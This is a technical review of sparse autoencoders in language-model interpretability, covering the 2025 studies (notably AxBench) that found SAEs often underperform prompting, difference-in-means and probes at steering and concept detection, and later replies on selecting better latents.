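# Sparse autoencoders tested against simple baselines: the critiques of 2025 and the replies

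## What sparse autoencoders do and what they were compared with

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network with one wide hidden layer. Researchers train it to reproduce the internal activity of another network, usually a large language model, while keeping only a few of its own hidden units active at a time. They hope each hidden unit will represent one concept the language model uses, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge, so that people can read the model's internal state as a short list of concepts. SAEs became one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, after two groups applied them to language models in the autumn of 2023. In early 2025, four studies compared SAEs with simpler methods or with deliberately uninformative controls, and the SAEs often did no better.

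### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a long list of numbers for each token from layer to layer. In GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, the list has 12,288 entries and there are 96 layers. Each layer takes the list as input and adds its output to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and the numbers in it at a given layer the model's activations. A single entry rarely means anything by itself. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives one reason. Someone could multiply every such list by an arbitrary invertible matrix and undo the multiplication in the weights that use the list, which could change every entry without changing the model's behavior.

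Neurons inside a layer are also hard to interpret, although they look more promising because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, described a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like this, which respond to unrelated kinds of input, are called polysemantic.

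Most work on SAEs starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents each concept as a direction, called a feature, in the space of activations. An activation vector is then the sum of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

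A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, and a language model with 12,288 dimensions presumably uses far more concepts than that. If the directions only have to be nearly at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with n. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions in this way. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in tiny networks that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

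A reading along one direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active, which is called interference. Rare features are seldom active together, so sparsity keeps interference low. Sparsity also makes the features easier to recover. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that a single linear map can read back every combination of features only if the width of the layer grows nearly with the square of their number. Methods that exploit sparsity can succeed with a width roughly proportional to that number.

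### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a way to look for such directions without knowing them beforehand. It takes an activation vector x and computes a much longer vector z, commonly 16 to 64 times as long, from which it rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the original:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is a latent. Row i of the encoder matrix W_enc is the direction that detects latent i, and column i of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction that latent i adds to the reconstruction. The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero, and b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. Many papers also call latents "features", which assumes the disputed claim that each latent matches something the model itself uses.

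Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise a loss over a large sample of activations:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared reconstruction error, S(z) is a penalty on activity in z, and λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy to trade for sparsity. Without the penalty, a hidden layer wider than its input could copy x, and we would learn nothing from it.

A two-dimensional example shows what the penalty does. Suppose the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), each of length one, and the activation is (2, 2). The SAE can write it as 2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1), with two latents active, or as about 2.8 × (0.71, 0.71), with one. Both reconstructions are exact, so they differ only in their penalty. If S counts active latents, the penalty is 2λ for two latents and λ for one. If S adds up their strengths, the penalties are 4λ and about 2.8λ. Either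 way, training pushes the SAE towards the single diagonal latent.

Whether the diagonal latent is correct depends on which features the language model uses, and the loss does not measure that. Suppose that (1, 0) is the model's feature for French and (0, 1) is its feature for legal language. The activation (2, 2) might then come from a French contract, and the SAE would use one latent for "French legal text" where the model uses two separate concepts. Feature absorption is a related distortion, in which a latent for a general concept stays inactive on certain words because a more specific latent already includes the general direction on those words.

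SAE designs differ mainly in how they keep z sparse. The ReLU design of Bricken and colleagues sets negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the strengths, the L1 norm. It would be better to penalise the number of active latents, whose average per token researchers call L0, but this count changes in jumps and gives gradient descent no slope to follow. L1 has a slope, but it penalises strong latents more than weak ones and so shrinks them all. In the example, a diagonal latent of strength s gives a loss of (2.83 − s)² + λs, which is smallest at s = 2.83 − λ/2, so the reconstruction always falls short of (2, 2). Scaling z down and W_dec up by the same factor would also lower the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, so Bricken and colleagues fixed the decoder directions at length one.

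ReLU also has trouble with overlapping directions. Suppose the encoder detects the diagonal latent along (0.71, 0.71). On the activation (2, 0), which the direction (1, 0) explains completely, the diagonal latent still receives a value of about 1.4. Lowering its offset by 1.4 removes this unwanted value but also cuts the latent's value on (2, 2) from 2.8 to 1.4. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, solved this with JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned threshold. It sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged, so a threshold of 2 removes the 1.4 and keeps the 2.8. JumpReLU SAEs penalise L0 directly. Because L0 provides no useful gradient, training estimates one from values close to the threshold.

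TopK SAEs need no sparsity penalty because they keep only the k largest latents for each token and set the rest to zero. With k = 1, the activation (2, 0) keeps its first latent, at 2, and loses the diagonal one, at 1.4. A token that carries little information gets as many latents as one that carries a lot. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxed this constraint by ranking latents across a whole batch of tokens and keeping k per token on average. The resulting SAE used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so one token's result no longer depends on the rest of the batch.

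Much of the research of 2024 went into such refinements, and researchers judged them by how well an SAE reconstructed activations at a given L0. A common measure is explained variance, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write as

1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

where E is the average over activations. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no improvement on guessing the average activation every time.

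### Labels and their scores

A trained SAE has thousands or even millions of unlabeled latents, and researchers use language models to label them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open pipeline for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran ten million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they then showed a second language model 40 short excerpts that activated it, with the activating tokens marked, and asked for a brief description to use as the label. They put the cost at $200 per million latents. The choice of excerpts strongly affected the labels: those based only on the strongest activations tended to be clear but too narrow, while those based on the whole range of strengths were sometimes too broad to be informative.

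An auto-interpretability score measures how well a label predicts where its latent is active. In the original method, which Bills and colleagues devised in 2023 for neurons, a language model uses the label to predict how strongly the neuron activates at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues introduced yes-or-no tests that take less. In detection, the language model identifies which whole excerpts activate the latent. In fuzzing, it is given excerpts with certain tokens marked and determines whether those are the tokens where the latent is active. A label that names the right tokens but misses their context can do well on fuzzing and poorly on detection.

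A description can score well even when it is too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covered every use of "stop" still scored well on the method of Bills and colleagues, because that method gives too little weight to false alarms. Even a perfect label describes only when a latent is active. Shi and colleagues note that a network does not necessarily use something just because people can describe it well.

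### Early successes and the missing answer key

In early work, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and found latents for DNA sequences, Hebrew script and Arabic script, among others. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron matched the latent, but an SAE trained on a second transformer, with a different random starting point, contained a latent whose activity correlated with it at 0.91. The paper states that these cases were hand-picked because they were easy to check. In parallel, Cunningham and colleagues applied SAEs to language models with several layers in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly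 Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023).

In 2024 researchers applied the method to the largest models. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, Claude brought up the bridge in every response. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. When they replaced the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a public set of JumpReLU SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, and most of the later tests used it.

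Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers couldn't check these dictionaries against them. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric of whether an SAE was working and found none satisfactory. They relied instead on manual inspection of latents, reconstruction error, how often latents were active, and toy models whose features they had built in. Later papers relied heavily on reconstruction, sparsity and readable labels, which are proxies that don't guarantee an SAE is working. Gao and colleagues pointed out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible activation, but would be of no interest.

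Several researchers concluded that SAEs had to be tested on tasks outside interpretability. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, argued that if SAEs improve understanding, they should improve performance on some downstream task, meaning a real task that is hard to fake. They could find only three cases where SAEs had helped with one: removing bias from a classifier, finding misaligned features in a model of human preferences, and stopping a model from writing regular expressions when labelled data were scarce. Each was a single example, and the rigour of the comparisons varied. In the blog post *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels called downstream applications the primary way to get feedback from the real world.

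At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reached a similar view when considering research priorities. They doubted that SAEs capture a canonical set of true concepts, or even that such a set exists. An imperfect tool could still be useful if it helped people debug a model or detect deception. But they reasoned that if SAEs will one day help with such tasks, they should already make it possible to do something that other methods can't easily do. This is a judgment about how research progresses more than a deduction, since a technique can be on the right track for years before it outperforms other methods at anything.

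### The rival methods

Most of the tasks researchers chose were either detecting whether a concept is present in a text or steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its activations while it runs. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for both, compares the main competing methods.

Prompting requires no access to a model's activations. To steer a model toward a concept, the experimenter puts an instruction asking for the concept before the user's request. In AxBench, a language model writes that instruction. To detect a concept in a text, the experimenter has a language model rate how strongly the concept is present.

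Fine-tuning continues the model's training on responses that contain the concept. It either changes all the weights or trains a small added set, which takes fewer computing resources, as in low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

Difference-in-means subtracts the mean activation on texts without a concept from the mean activation on texts with it, which gives a vector w. For a new activation h, the dot product h · w is a detection score, and replacing h with h + αw steers the model, where α sets the strength.

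A linear probe is a classifier of the form sigmoid(h · w), where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts w to make the probabilities fit the labelled examples as closely as possible. Wu and colleagues also steered with the probe's w in the same way as with difference-in-means.

An SAE does the same two jobs with one latent. The latent's value, σ(h · w_enc + b_enc), is the detection score, and adding a multiple of its decoder direction steers the model. Difference-in-means, the probe and the SAE therefore all use directions in the same space, but they find them differently. Difference-in-means and probes start from a named concept and labelled examples of it, whereas an SAE is trained on unlabelled text, and the experimenter then has to find a suitable latent by its label or by testing latents on examples. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that it would be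 unsurprising for a probe to win on data like its own training data. An SAE might do better where, for instance, labelled examples are few or the test data differ from the training data.

Sparse probing is the usual way to look for that advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues run each labelled text through the language model, take the activation at the last token and pass it through the SAE's encoder. They keep the k latents whose mean values differ most between the positive and negative examples, then train a logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as an ordinary linear probe, on those k values alone. A classifier with only a few meaningful inputs should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns than one with thousands of raw activation values. Gao and colleagues had earlier used the extreme version, k = 1, to check whether an SAE contained a latent for each of 61 known distinctions.

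The standard metric for detection is AUROC, which some papers shorten to AUC. It is the chance that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

Researchers can also test the measures themselves, without a downstream task, by using a null model, which is a comparison that should score poorly. One example is a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on such models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. If the usual scores reflect what a model has learned, they should be much lower for these SAEs than for SAEs from a trained model.

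The four critiques appeared within two months. Wu and colleagues released AxBench on 28 January 2025. Prompting beat every other method at steering, and SAEs were well behind the best methods at both steering and concept detection. On 29 January, Heap and colleagues reported that SAEs' interpretability scores on random transformers were often close to those on trained ones. On 23 February, Kantamneni and colleagues published their probing study, which found no consistent gain from adding SAEs to standard methods. On 26 March, Smith and colleagues reported that linear probes had beaten SAEs at recognising harmful requests, and that their team was giving fundamental SAE research lower priority.

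## AxBench: steering and concept detection on 500 concepts

AxBench compares SAEs, prompting, fine-tuning and several other methods on two tasks, steering and concept detection, using 500 concepts. Most of these are much more mundane than the Golden Gate Bridge, which Anthropic made Claude bring up in every response. On a Stanford University page in 2026, AxBench co-author Christopher Potts criticized Anthropic's researchers for not comparing that result with simply asking for the bridge in a prompt. He added that his group had built the benchmark in a few months on a tiny budget.

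### The concepts and the texts

The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, which has labels for many of the Gemma Scope SAEs. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini wrote most of these labels. Wu and colleagues copied the labels in November 2024 and sampled 500 for each of four sites: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. They used the instruction-tuned versions of both models, which Google had trained further to follow requests. Typical concepts are "References to rental services and associated equipment" and "Layout attributes in a UI design context". Roughly two thirds of the concepts belong to ordinary text, a quarter to code and the rest to mathematics.

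Drawing the concepts from this list helped the SAEs, because every concept was sure to have a latent with that label. But it also made their scores depend on the labels being right, because the SAEs had to use whichever latent had the label, while the other methods learned from texts written to fit it.

Each concept had 144 training texts, half of them positive. For each positive example, GPT-4o mini was prompted to answer a randomly chosen instruction and work the concept into its answer while avoiding words from the concept's description. The negative examples were ordinary answers from the Gemma model under test and were the same for every concept. The texts for one concept cost less than a cent.

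For the detection test, Wu and colleagues made about 72 further texts per concept, including hard negatives. To write these, GPT-4o mini listed words related to the concept, looked for a second, unrelated meaning of each, and wrote an answer that used the word in that sense. For a concept about rivers, such a text might mention a bank that lends money. A detector that only recognises the word would wrongly flag this text. The training texts contained no hard negatives.

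### How each method finds its direction

Difference-in-means and the SAE both steer by adding αw to each activation h. For difference-in-means, w is mean(H⁺) − mean(H⁻), scaled to length one, where H⁺ and H⁻ are the activations of all tokens in the positive and negative examples. For the SAE, w is the decoder direction of the latent whose label supplied the concept. The strength α is a steering factor multiplied by the largest activation found for the concept. Wu and colleagues tried 14 factors for every concept.

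Anthropic had instead steered Claude by clamping, which fixes a latent at a chosen value regardless of its previous value. Wu and colleagues also tried clamping, but it averaged 0.088 on their steering score, against 0.165 for addition. Their main results therefore use addition, which worked better for SAEs.

They also introduced a method of their own, rank-1 representation fine-tuning (ReFT-r1), which learns one vector w for both jobs. On token i, its detection score is

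aᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ · w)

During training, the method averages the k highest scores in the text and adds that multiple of w to every token:

hᵢ → hᵢ + mw, where m = (1/k) × (sum of the k largest aᵢ)

If k is 2 and the scores on four tokens are 0, 3, 0.5 and 5, then m is 4 and every token receives 4w. Training chooses w to minimise

−Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) + λ Σ |aᵢ|

The first sum runs over the tokens yₜ of an example answer to the instruction x. It is small when the model, with the intervention on, gives each token a high probability given the tokens before it. The second sum covers only the tokens outside the top k, so it pushes the detection score towards zero on most of the text. In the example it adds 0.5λ. The loss is low for a vector that is active on only a few tokens and makes the model more likely to write the example answers. At test time, ReFT-r1 steers with h + αw, as difference-in-means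 does.

Four more methods, including the linear probe, each find a single direction. The supervised steering vector (SSV) is trained only to make the positive answers more probable. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which the positive examples vary most, and linear artificial tomography (LAT) applies the same calculation to differences between random pairs of examples.

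The steering test also included prompting and three fine-tuning methods: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and LoReFT, which learns a low-rank change to the activations instead of the weights. GPT-4o mini wrote the steering prompts, sometimes with examples.

### Scoring a steered answer

Wu and colleagues took ten requests per concept from AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions, and had the steered model answer each in up to 128 tokens. GPT-4o mini then rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporated the concept (c), how closely it related to the request (i) and how fluent it was (f). Each rating had its own prompt because, with a single combined prompt, the judge tended to overlook a missing concept when the reply followed the request. The fluency rating was meant to catch replies made of relevant but incoherent fragments.

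The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0. A fluent response about the concept that doesn't address the request therefore scores 0, even if its ratings are 2, 0 and 2, which have an ordinary average of 1.33.

In one of the paper's examples, the request was to explain natural selection and the concept was positive sentiment and enjoyable experiences. The prompted model compared evolution to a sculptor at work and explained how birds with better beaks have more offspring. Its ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give a score of 1.5. The SAE-steered model wrote that natural selection "was a resounding success!" and described it as an event with enthusiastic attendees. Its ratings of 1, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.2.

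The best steering factor, α, differs from concept to concept. If α is too small, the concept doesn't appear, but raising α made replies less relevant to the request for every steering method. The researchers chose the factor that scored highest on five of the ten requests and reported its score on the other five.

### Steering results

The table gives averages over the four sites. The win rate is the share of concepts on which a method scored higher than the SAE, with ties counted as half.

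| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Win rate against the SAE | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 94.5% | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 89.0% | – |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | 88.8% | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 82.5% | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 81.8% | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 58.7% | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 50.0% | 0.695 |
| SAE-A (latent chosen with labelled data) | 0.157 | 48.8% | 0.917 |
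| LAT | 0.127 | 45.8% | 0.712 |
| PCA | 0.105 | 43.1% | 0.652 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 43.0% | 0.940 |
| SSV | 0.026 | 34.3% | 0.912 |
| Bag-of-words | – | – | 0.914 |

With ratings of 0, 1 and 2, a reply can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Since no score falls between 0 and 1, the SAE's average of 0.165 means that at least 83% of its steered replies scored 0, because they lacked the concept, had nothing to do with the request or were not fluent. By the same calculation, at least 76% of difference-in-means replies scored 0, as did between about 11% and 55% of prompted replies.

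The paper's subtitle, *Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*, holds for prompting and difference-in-means, but not for every simple method. The linear probe, PCA, LAT and the supervised steering vector all scored below the SAE, even though the probe and the steering vector were trained on labelled examples of each concept. Among the methods that steer with a single direction, the SAE came third, behind ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means.

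Some of those low scores may reflect the tuning. Wu and colleagues chose learning rates and other training settings on ten concepts, and for every method that can detect concepts, they picked the settings that gave the best detection. Settings chosen for steering might have raised the scores of the probe and the supervised steering vector. Difference-in-means has no such settings, so its lead over the SAE is less open to this objection.

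That lead depended on the layer, as the scores at each site show:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

At the earlier layer of each model, difference-in-means scored almost 70% higher than the SAE. At the later layers, both methods scored poorly, and their scores were close.

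The gap between prompting and methods that steer with a single direction is much wider, and it grew with model size. ReFT-r1 nearly matched prompting at layer 10 of the 2B model but reached well under half of prompting's score at layer 31 of the 9B model. Much of AxBench's negative result therefore applies to activation steering in general, not to SAEs in particular. The comparison also favors prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?* that it can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. The objection is fair when the result is used to judge SAEs as a theory of the model's features, but it matters less to someone who wants to control a model and can simply write a prompt.

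Activation steering has since improved. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained steering vectors on preferences between answers and substantially narrowed the gap with prompting. HyperSteer now ranks first for steering on Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, with a score of 0.917. It has scores at only two of the four sites, and its lead there is small, since prompting averages 0.903 at those two.

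A steering score built on three ratings can also miss damage to the model's other behaviour. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods on AxBench's concepts with the same two Gemma models and added measures of knowledge, mathematics, social bias, refusals and other behaviour. No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting on either model without doing more harm on average across eleven such measures. They also compared how well steering carried over to other languages, but only for methods that improved the 2B model's overall score by at least 0.1 in English. This excluded the SAE, SAE-A and the linear probe, but not difference-in-means.

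### Detection, and what choosing a better latent changed

For detection, each method scores every token of a text and then combines the token scores into one. This combined score is the maximum in the paper's description of the test, but the results section mentions the mean.

Difference-in-means reached 0.942, the linear probe 0.940 and ReFT-r1 0.938, with no statistically significant difference between them. The SAE reached 0.695. Wu and colleagues also tried a more realistic mixture in which only about 1% of the texts contained the concept. The ranking hardly changed and the SAEs still did poorly, although sparse latents might have had an advantage there because they should be inactive on most text.

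The SAE had no access to the 144 training texts, so the researchers built a second version, SAE-A, that did. SAE-A does not use the latents' labels. It records each latent's highest activation on each training text, computes the AUROC of those values, and keeps the latent with the highest AUROC. On the test texts, the chosen latents averaged an AUROC of 0.917, a little below prompting and well above the 0.695 of the labelled latents.

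SAE and SAE-A used the same dictionary, so most of the SAE's shortfall in detection came from the choice of latent. For many concepts, some latent separated the texts well, but the label led to a different one. A person who searches Neuronpedia for a concept and trusts the label would make the same mistake. But SAE-A needs labelled examples to find the better latent, and anyone who has those can compute a difference-in-means, which did slightly better and needs no SAE.

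Steering did not improve, with SAE-A scoring 0.157 against 0.165 for the labelled latents. If wrong labels were the only problem, latents shown to respond to the concept should have steered better. Wu and colleagues concluded that better classification does not directly lead to better steering. The linear probe is an even clearer example, since it had one of the best detection scores and one of the worst steering scores.

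A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a concept of strength c adds c × (1, 0) to the activation, and an unrelated feature of strength n adds n × (1, 1). The activation is then (c + n, n). The direction (1, −1) detects the concept perfectly, because (c + n) − n = c for any n. But adding (1, −1) is the same as adding 2 × (1, 0) and subtracting (1, 1), so it strengthens the concept and suppresses the unrelated feature. If the unrelated feature is equally strong in both sets of texts, difference-in-means would find (1, 0), and adding that would change only the concept. This may be why difference-in-means steered better than the probe while detecting equally well, though Wu and colleagues did not test the explanation.

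SAE-A selects latents by what their encoder directions detect, then steers with their decoder directions. A latent can respond reliably to a concept in the input and still have little influence on the model's output. The SAE-A result therefore rules out only one way of choosing latents for steering. The dictionary may still contain latents that steer well, and later researchers raised the SAE's steering score by choosing latents differently.

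### How hard the detection task was

The bag-of-words baseline counts the words in a text and trains a logistic regression on the counts. It uses none of Gemma's activations and ignores word order, yet it reached 0.914, far above the labelled SAE latents, almost equal to SAE-A and 0.028 below difference-in-means.

Vocabulary alone was therefore enough for most of the task, even though GPT-4o mini had instructions to avoid the words in the concept's description. An AUROC of 0.94 on these texts is weak evidence that a method has found the model's own representation of an abstract idea, since it could have found a direction for a few telltale words instead. Wu and colleagues included the baseline because texts written by language models contain statistical biases that a word counter can use.

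The way they made the data introduced two such biases. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negative ones, so a classifier could learn to tell the two models' writing apart. The instructions for positive examples also matched the concept's genre, while those for negative examples came 70% from ordinary text, 15% from code and 15% from mathematics. For a programming concept, a detector of computer code in general would separate the positive texts from most of the negative ones.

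Hard negatives counter both shortcuts because GPT-4o mini wrote them and they contain words related to the concept. But some concepts have none, because GPT-4o mini had instructions to return nothing for very broad, vague or technical concepts, which probably excluded many of those about code. For the training data in their steering tests, Yang and colleagues later had one model answer each instruction twice, once with the concept and once without it, which removed the differences in authorship and instructions.

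The labelled latents' score of 0.695 is still poor, because the task is easy and a latent that was active wherever its label applied would have scored far higher. The easy task does make the ranking less informative near the top, where six methods that use activations or a language model score within 0.03 of a word counter. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided the problem of synthetic text by using real datasets in their probing study.

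### The judge, the models and the labels

In AxBench, GPT-4o mini wrote some of the labels, the positive training texts and the steering prompts, and also judged the results. ReFT-r1 and the fine-tuned models learned to imitate its way of expressing a concept, which may have led it to rate their outputs higher. The SAEs had no such training. Yang and colleagues cite a human check of this kind of judging in which five people rated 30 replies each. The judge's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 correlation among the people. By that measure the judge was as good as another person, though the people agreed only moderately with each other.

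The ratings printed for one of the paper's samples look wrong. The reply is full of sunshine, laughter and picnics, never mentions natural selection, and appears under a heading that describes it as fluent but irrelevant. Yet it is rated 0 for the concept, 2 for the request and 1 for fluency, roughly the reverse of what a reader would expect. The previous sample has the same ratings, so this may be a copying error rather than a misjudgment.

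The SAEs for the 2B model were also trained on the base version, whereas AxBench tested the instruction-tuned one. Google DeepMind had not released SAEs for the tuned version when AxBench came out, and using the base model's SAEs in such cases was common practice. There is little evidence that this mismatch lowered the scores. For the 9B model, Wu and colleagues had SAEs trained on the tuned version, yet the average detection score was lower (0.645 against 0.745 for the 2B model) and the steering scores were almost identical. The two models differ in other ways, including the size of their SAE dictionaries, so the mismatch could still have had a small effect.

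Wu and colleagues attributed the SAEs' poor results at least partly to Neuronpedia's labels, which they said lean towards particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. They wrote that better labelling might improve the results. Jørgensen and Hansen add that relying on Neuronpedia also restricted the choice of SAEs. The ones with labels had a high L0, and earlier research had found that readable latents were more likely to be useful for steering when L0 was low.

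## Replies on steering: choosing and labelling latents better

SAEs may have steered poorly in AxBench because their dictionaries lack directions that steer well, or because Wu and colleagues chose the wrong ones. Several groups have since argued that good directions exist and proposed ways to find them. Better labels alone were unlikely to be enough, because SAE-A, which ignores labels and picks the latent that best detects a concept, steered no better than latents chosen by label.

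### Detecting a concept and producing it

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the latents that detect a concept are mostly different from the ones that produce it. They call a latent an input feature if its activity follows the words in the text, and an output feature if it makes the model write particular words. They scored each latent on both roles.

Both scores start from a list of 20 representative tokens, which a technique called the logit lens supplies. It treats the latent's decoder direction as if it were the model's final activation and computes which tokens that activation would favor. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest tokens that appear on this list:

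S_in = |{t ∈ T : t ∈ ℓ}| / |T|

Here ℓ is the list and T contains the tokens on which the latent was most active, taken from up to 100 sentences on Neuronpedia. For the output score, Arad and colleagues ran the model on the neutral phrase "In my experience," with and without strongly amplifying the latent. In each run they found the representative token that ranked highest among the model's predictions for the next token, and computed

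P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

S_out = P(amplified) − P(normal)

where r is that token's rank, p its probability and |V| the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens, so the first factor is close to 1 for any token with a noticeable probability. The output score is therefore roughly how much the latent raises the probability of its likeliest representative token. It takes about six seconds per latent and needs no examples of the concept.

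One latent at layer 8 had the representative tokens "primary", "Primary" and similar forms. Its input score was 0.82, but its output score was 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately had no relevant effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent at layer 22, whose representative tokens were forms of "hair", had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl in a crowd with messy hair.

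Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern was reversed. Few latents scored high on both, and amplifying those that did often produced words associated with the concept instead of the concept itself. For example, amplifying a latent for "contact" made the model write about lenses.

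To test the output score, they steered with the latents and counted how many representative tokens appeared in each short text. The average was between 0.5 and 0.6 for all latents and between 1.1 and 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of latents at random made no significant difference. This test is partly circular, because the output score selects latents that make those tokens more likely. AxBench is a more independent test, since its judge compares the text with the latent's Neuronpedia label.

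### The gains on AxBench

Arad and colleagues repeated the AxBench steering test on the instruction-tuned 9B model, first with all the labelled latents and then with only those above a minimum output score. The table lists their results, followed by three of the scores that Wu and colleagues published.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
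| SAE, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| SAE, published | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| ReFT-r1, published | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, published | 0.602 | 0.580 |

With the strictest filter, the SAE beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31 and reached 87% of its score at layer 20. The paper gives 90.7%, which is the ratio to LoRA's score. The two- to threefold gain that Arad and colleagues describe is relative to the published SAE scores. The filtered score was 1.9 times that of their own unfiltered run at layer 20 and 1.2 times at layer 31.

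The unfiltered run scored higher than the original even though it used the same latents. Arad and colleagues suggest that different requests or an unstable judge may explain this. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o mini, and they matched the requests to the concept's genre, for example by pairing a mathematical concept with a mathematical problem. Matching them makes it easier for a reply to include the concept and still address the request.

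Arad and colleagues also calculated the score differently. Wu and colleagues took the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each reply and then averaged over replies, while Arad and colleagues averaged each rating over five replies and then took the harmonic mean. Suppose one reply expresses the concept but ignores the request, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and another does the opposite, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2. Both score 0 by the original method, so their average is 0. By the newer method, the average ratings are 1, 1 and 2, which give a score of 1.2. The newer method can never give a lower result than the original, and it would probably have raised the scores of ReFT-r1 and LoRA as well. The SAE's win at layer 31 therefore doesn't come from a fair comparison, but the gain from filtering is unaffected because both runs used the same method.

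A bigger problem is that AxBench pairs each concept with one latent, so when Arad and colleagues dropped a latent, they also dropped its concept from the average. The published scores of the other methods cover all 500 concepts at each layer, while the filtered SAE was scored only on concepts whose latents were likely to work. In their earlier sample of latents from all layers, a threshold of just 0.01 removed about 60%. Researchers can use the output score to identify latents that will probably steer badly, but it doesn't give them a better latent for the same concept.

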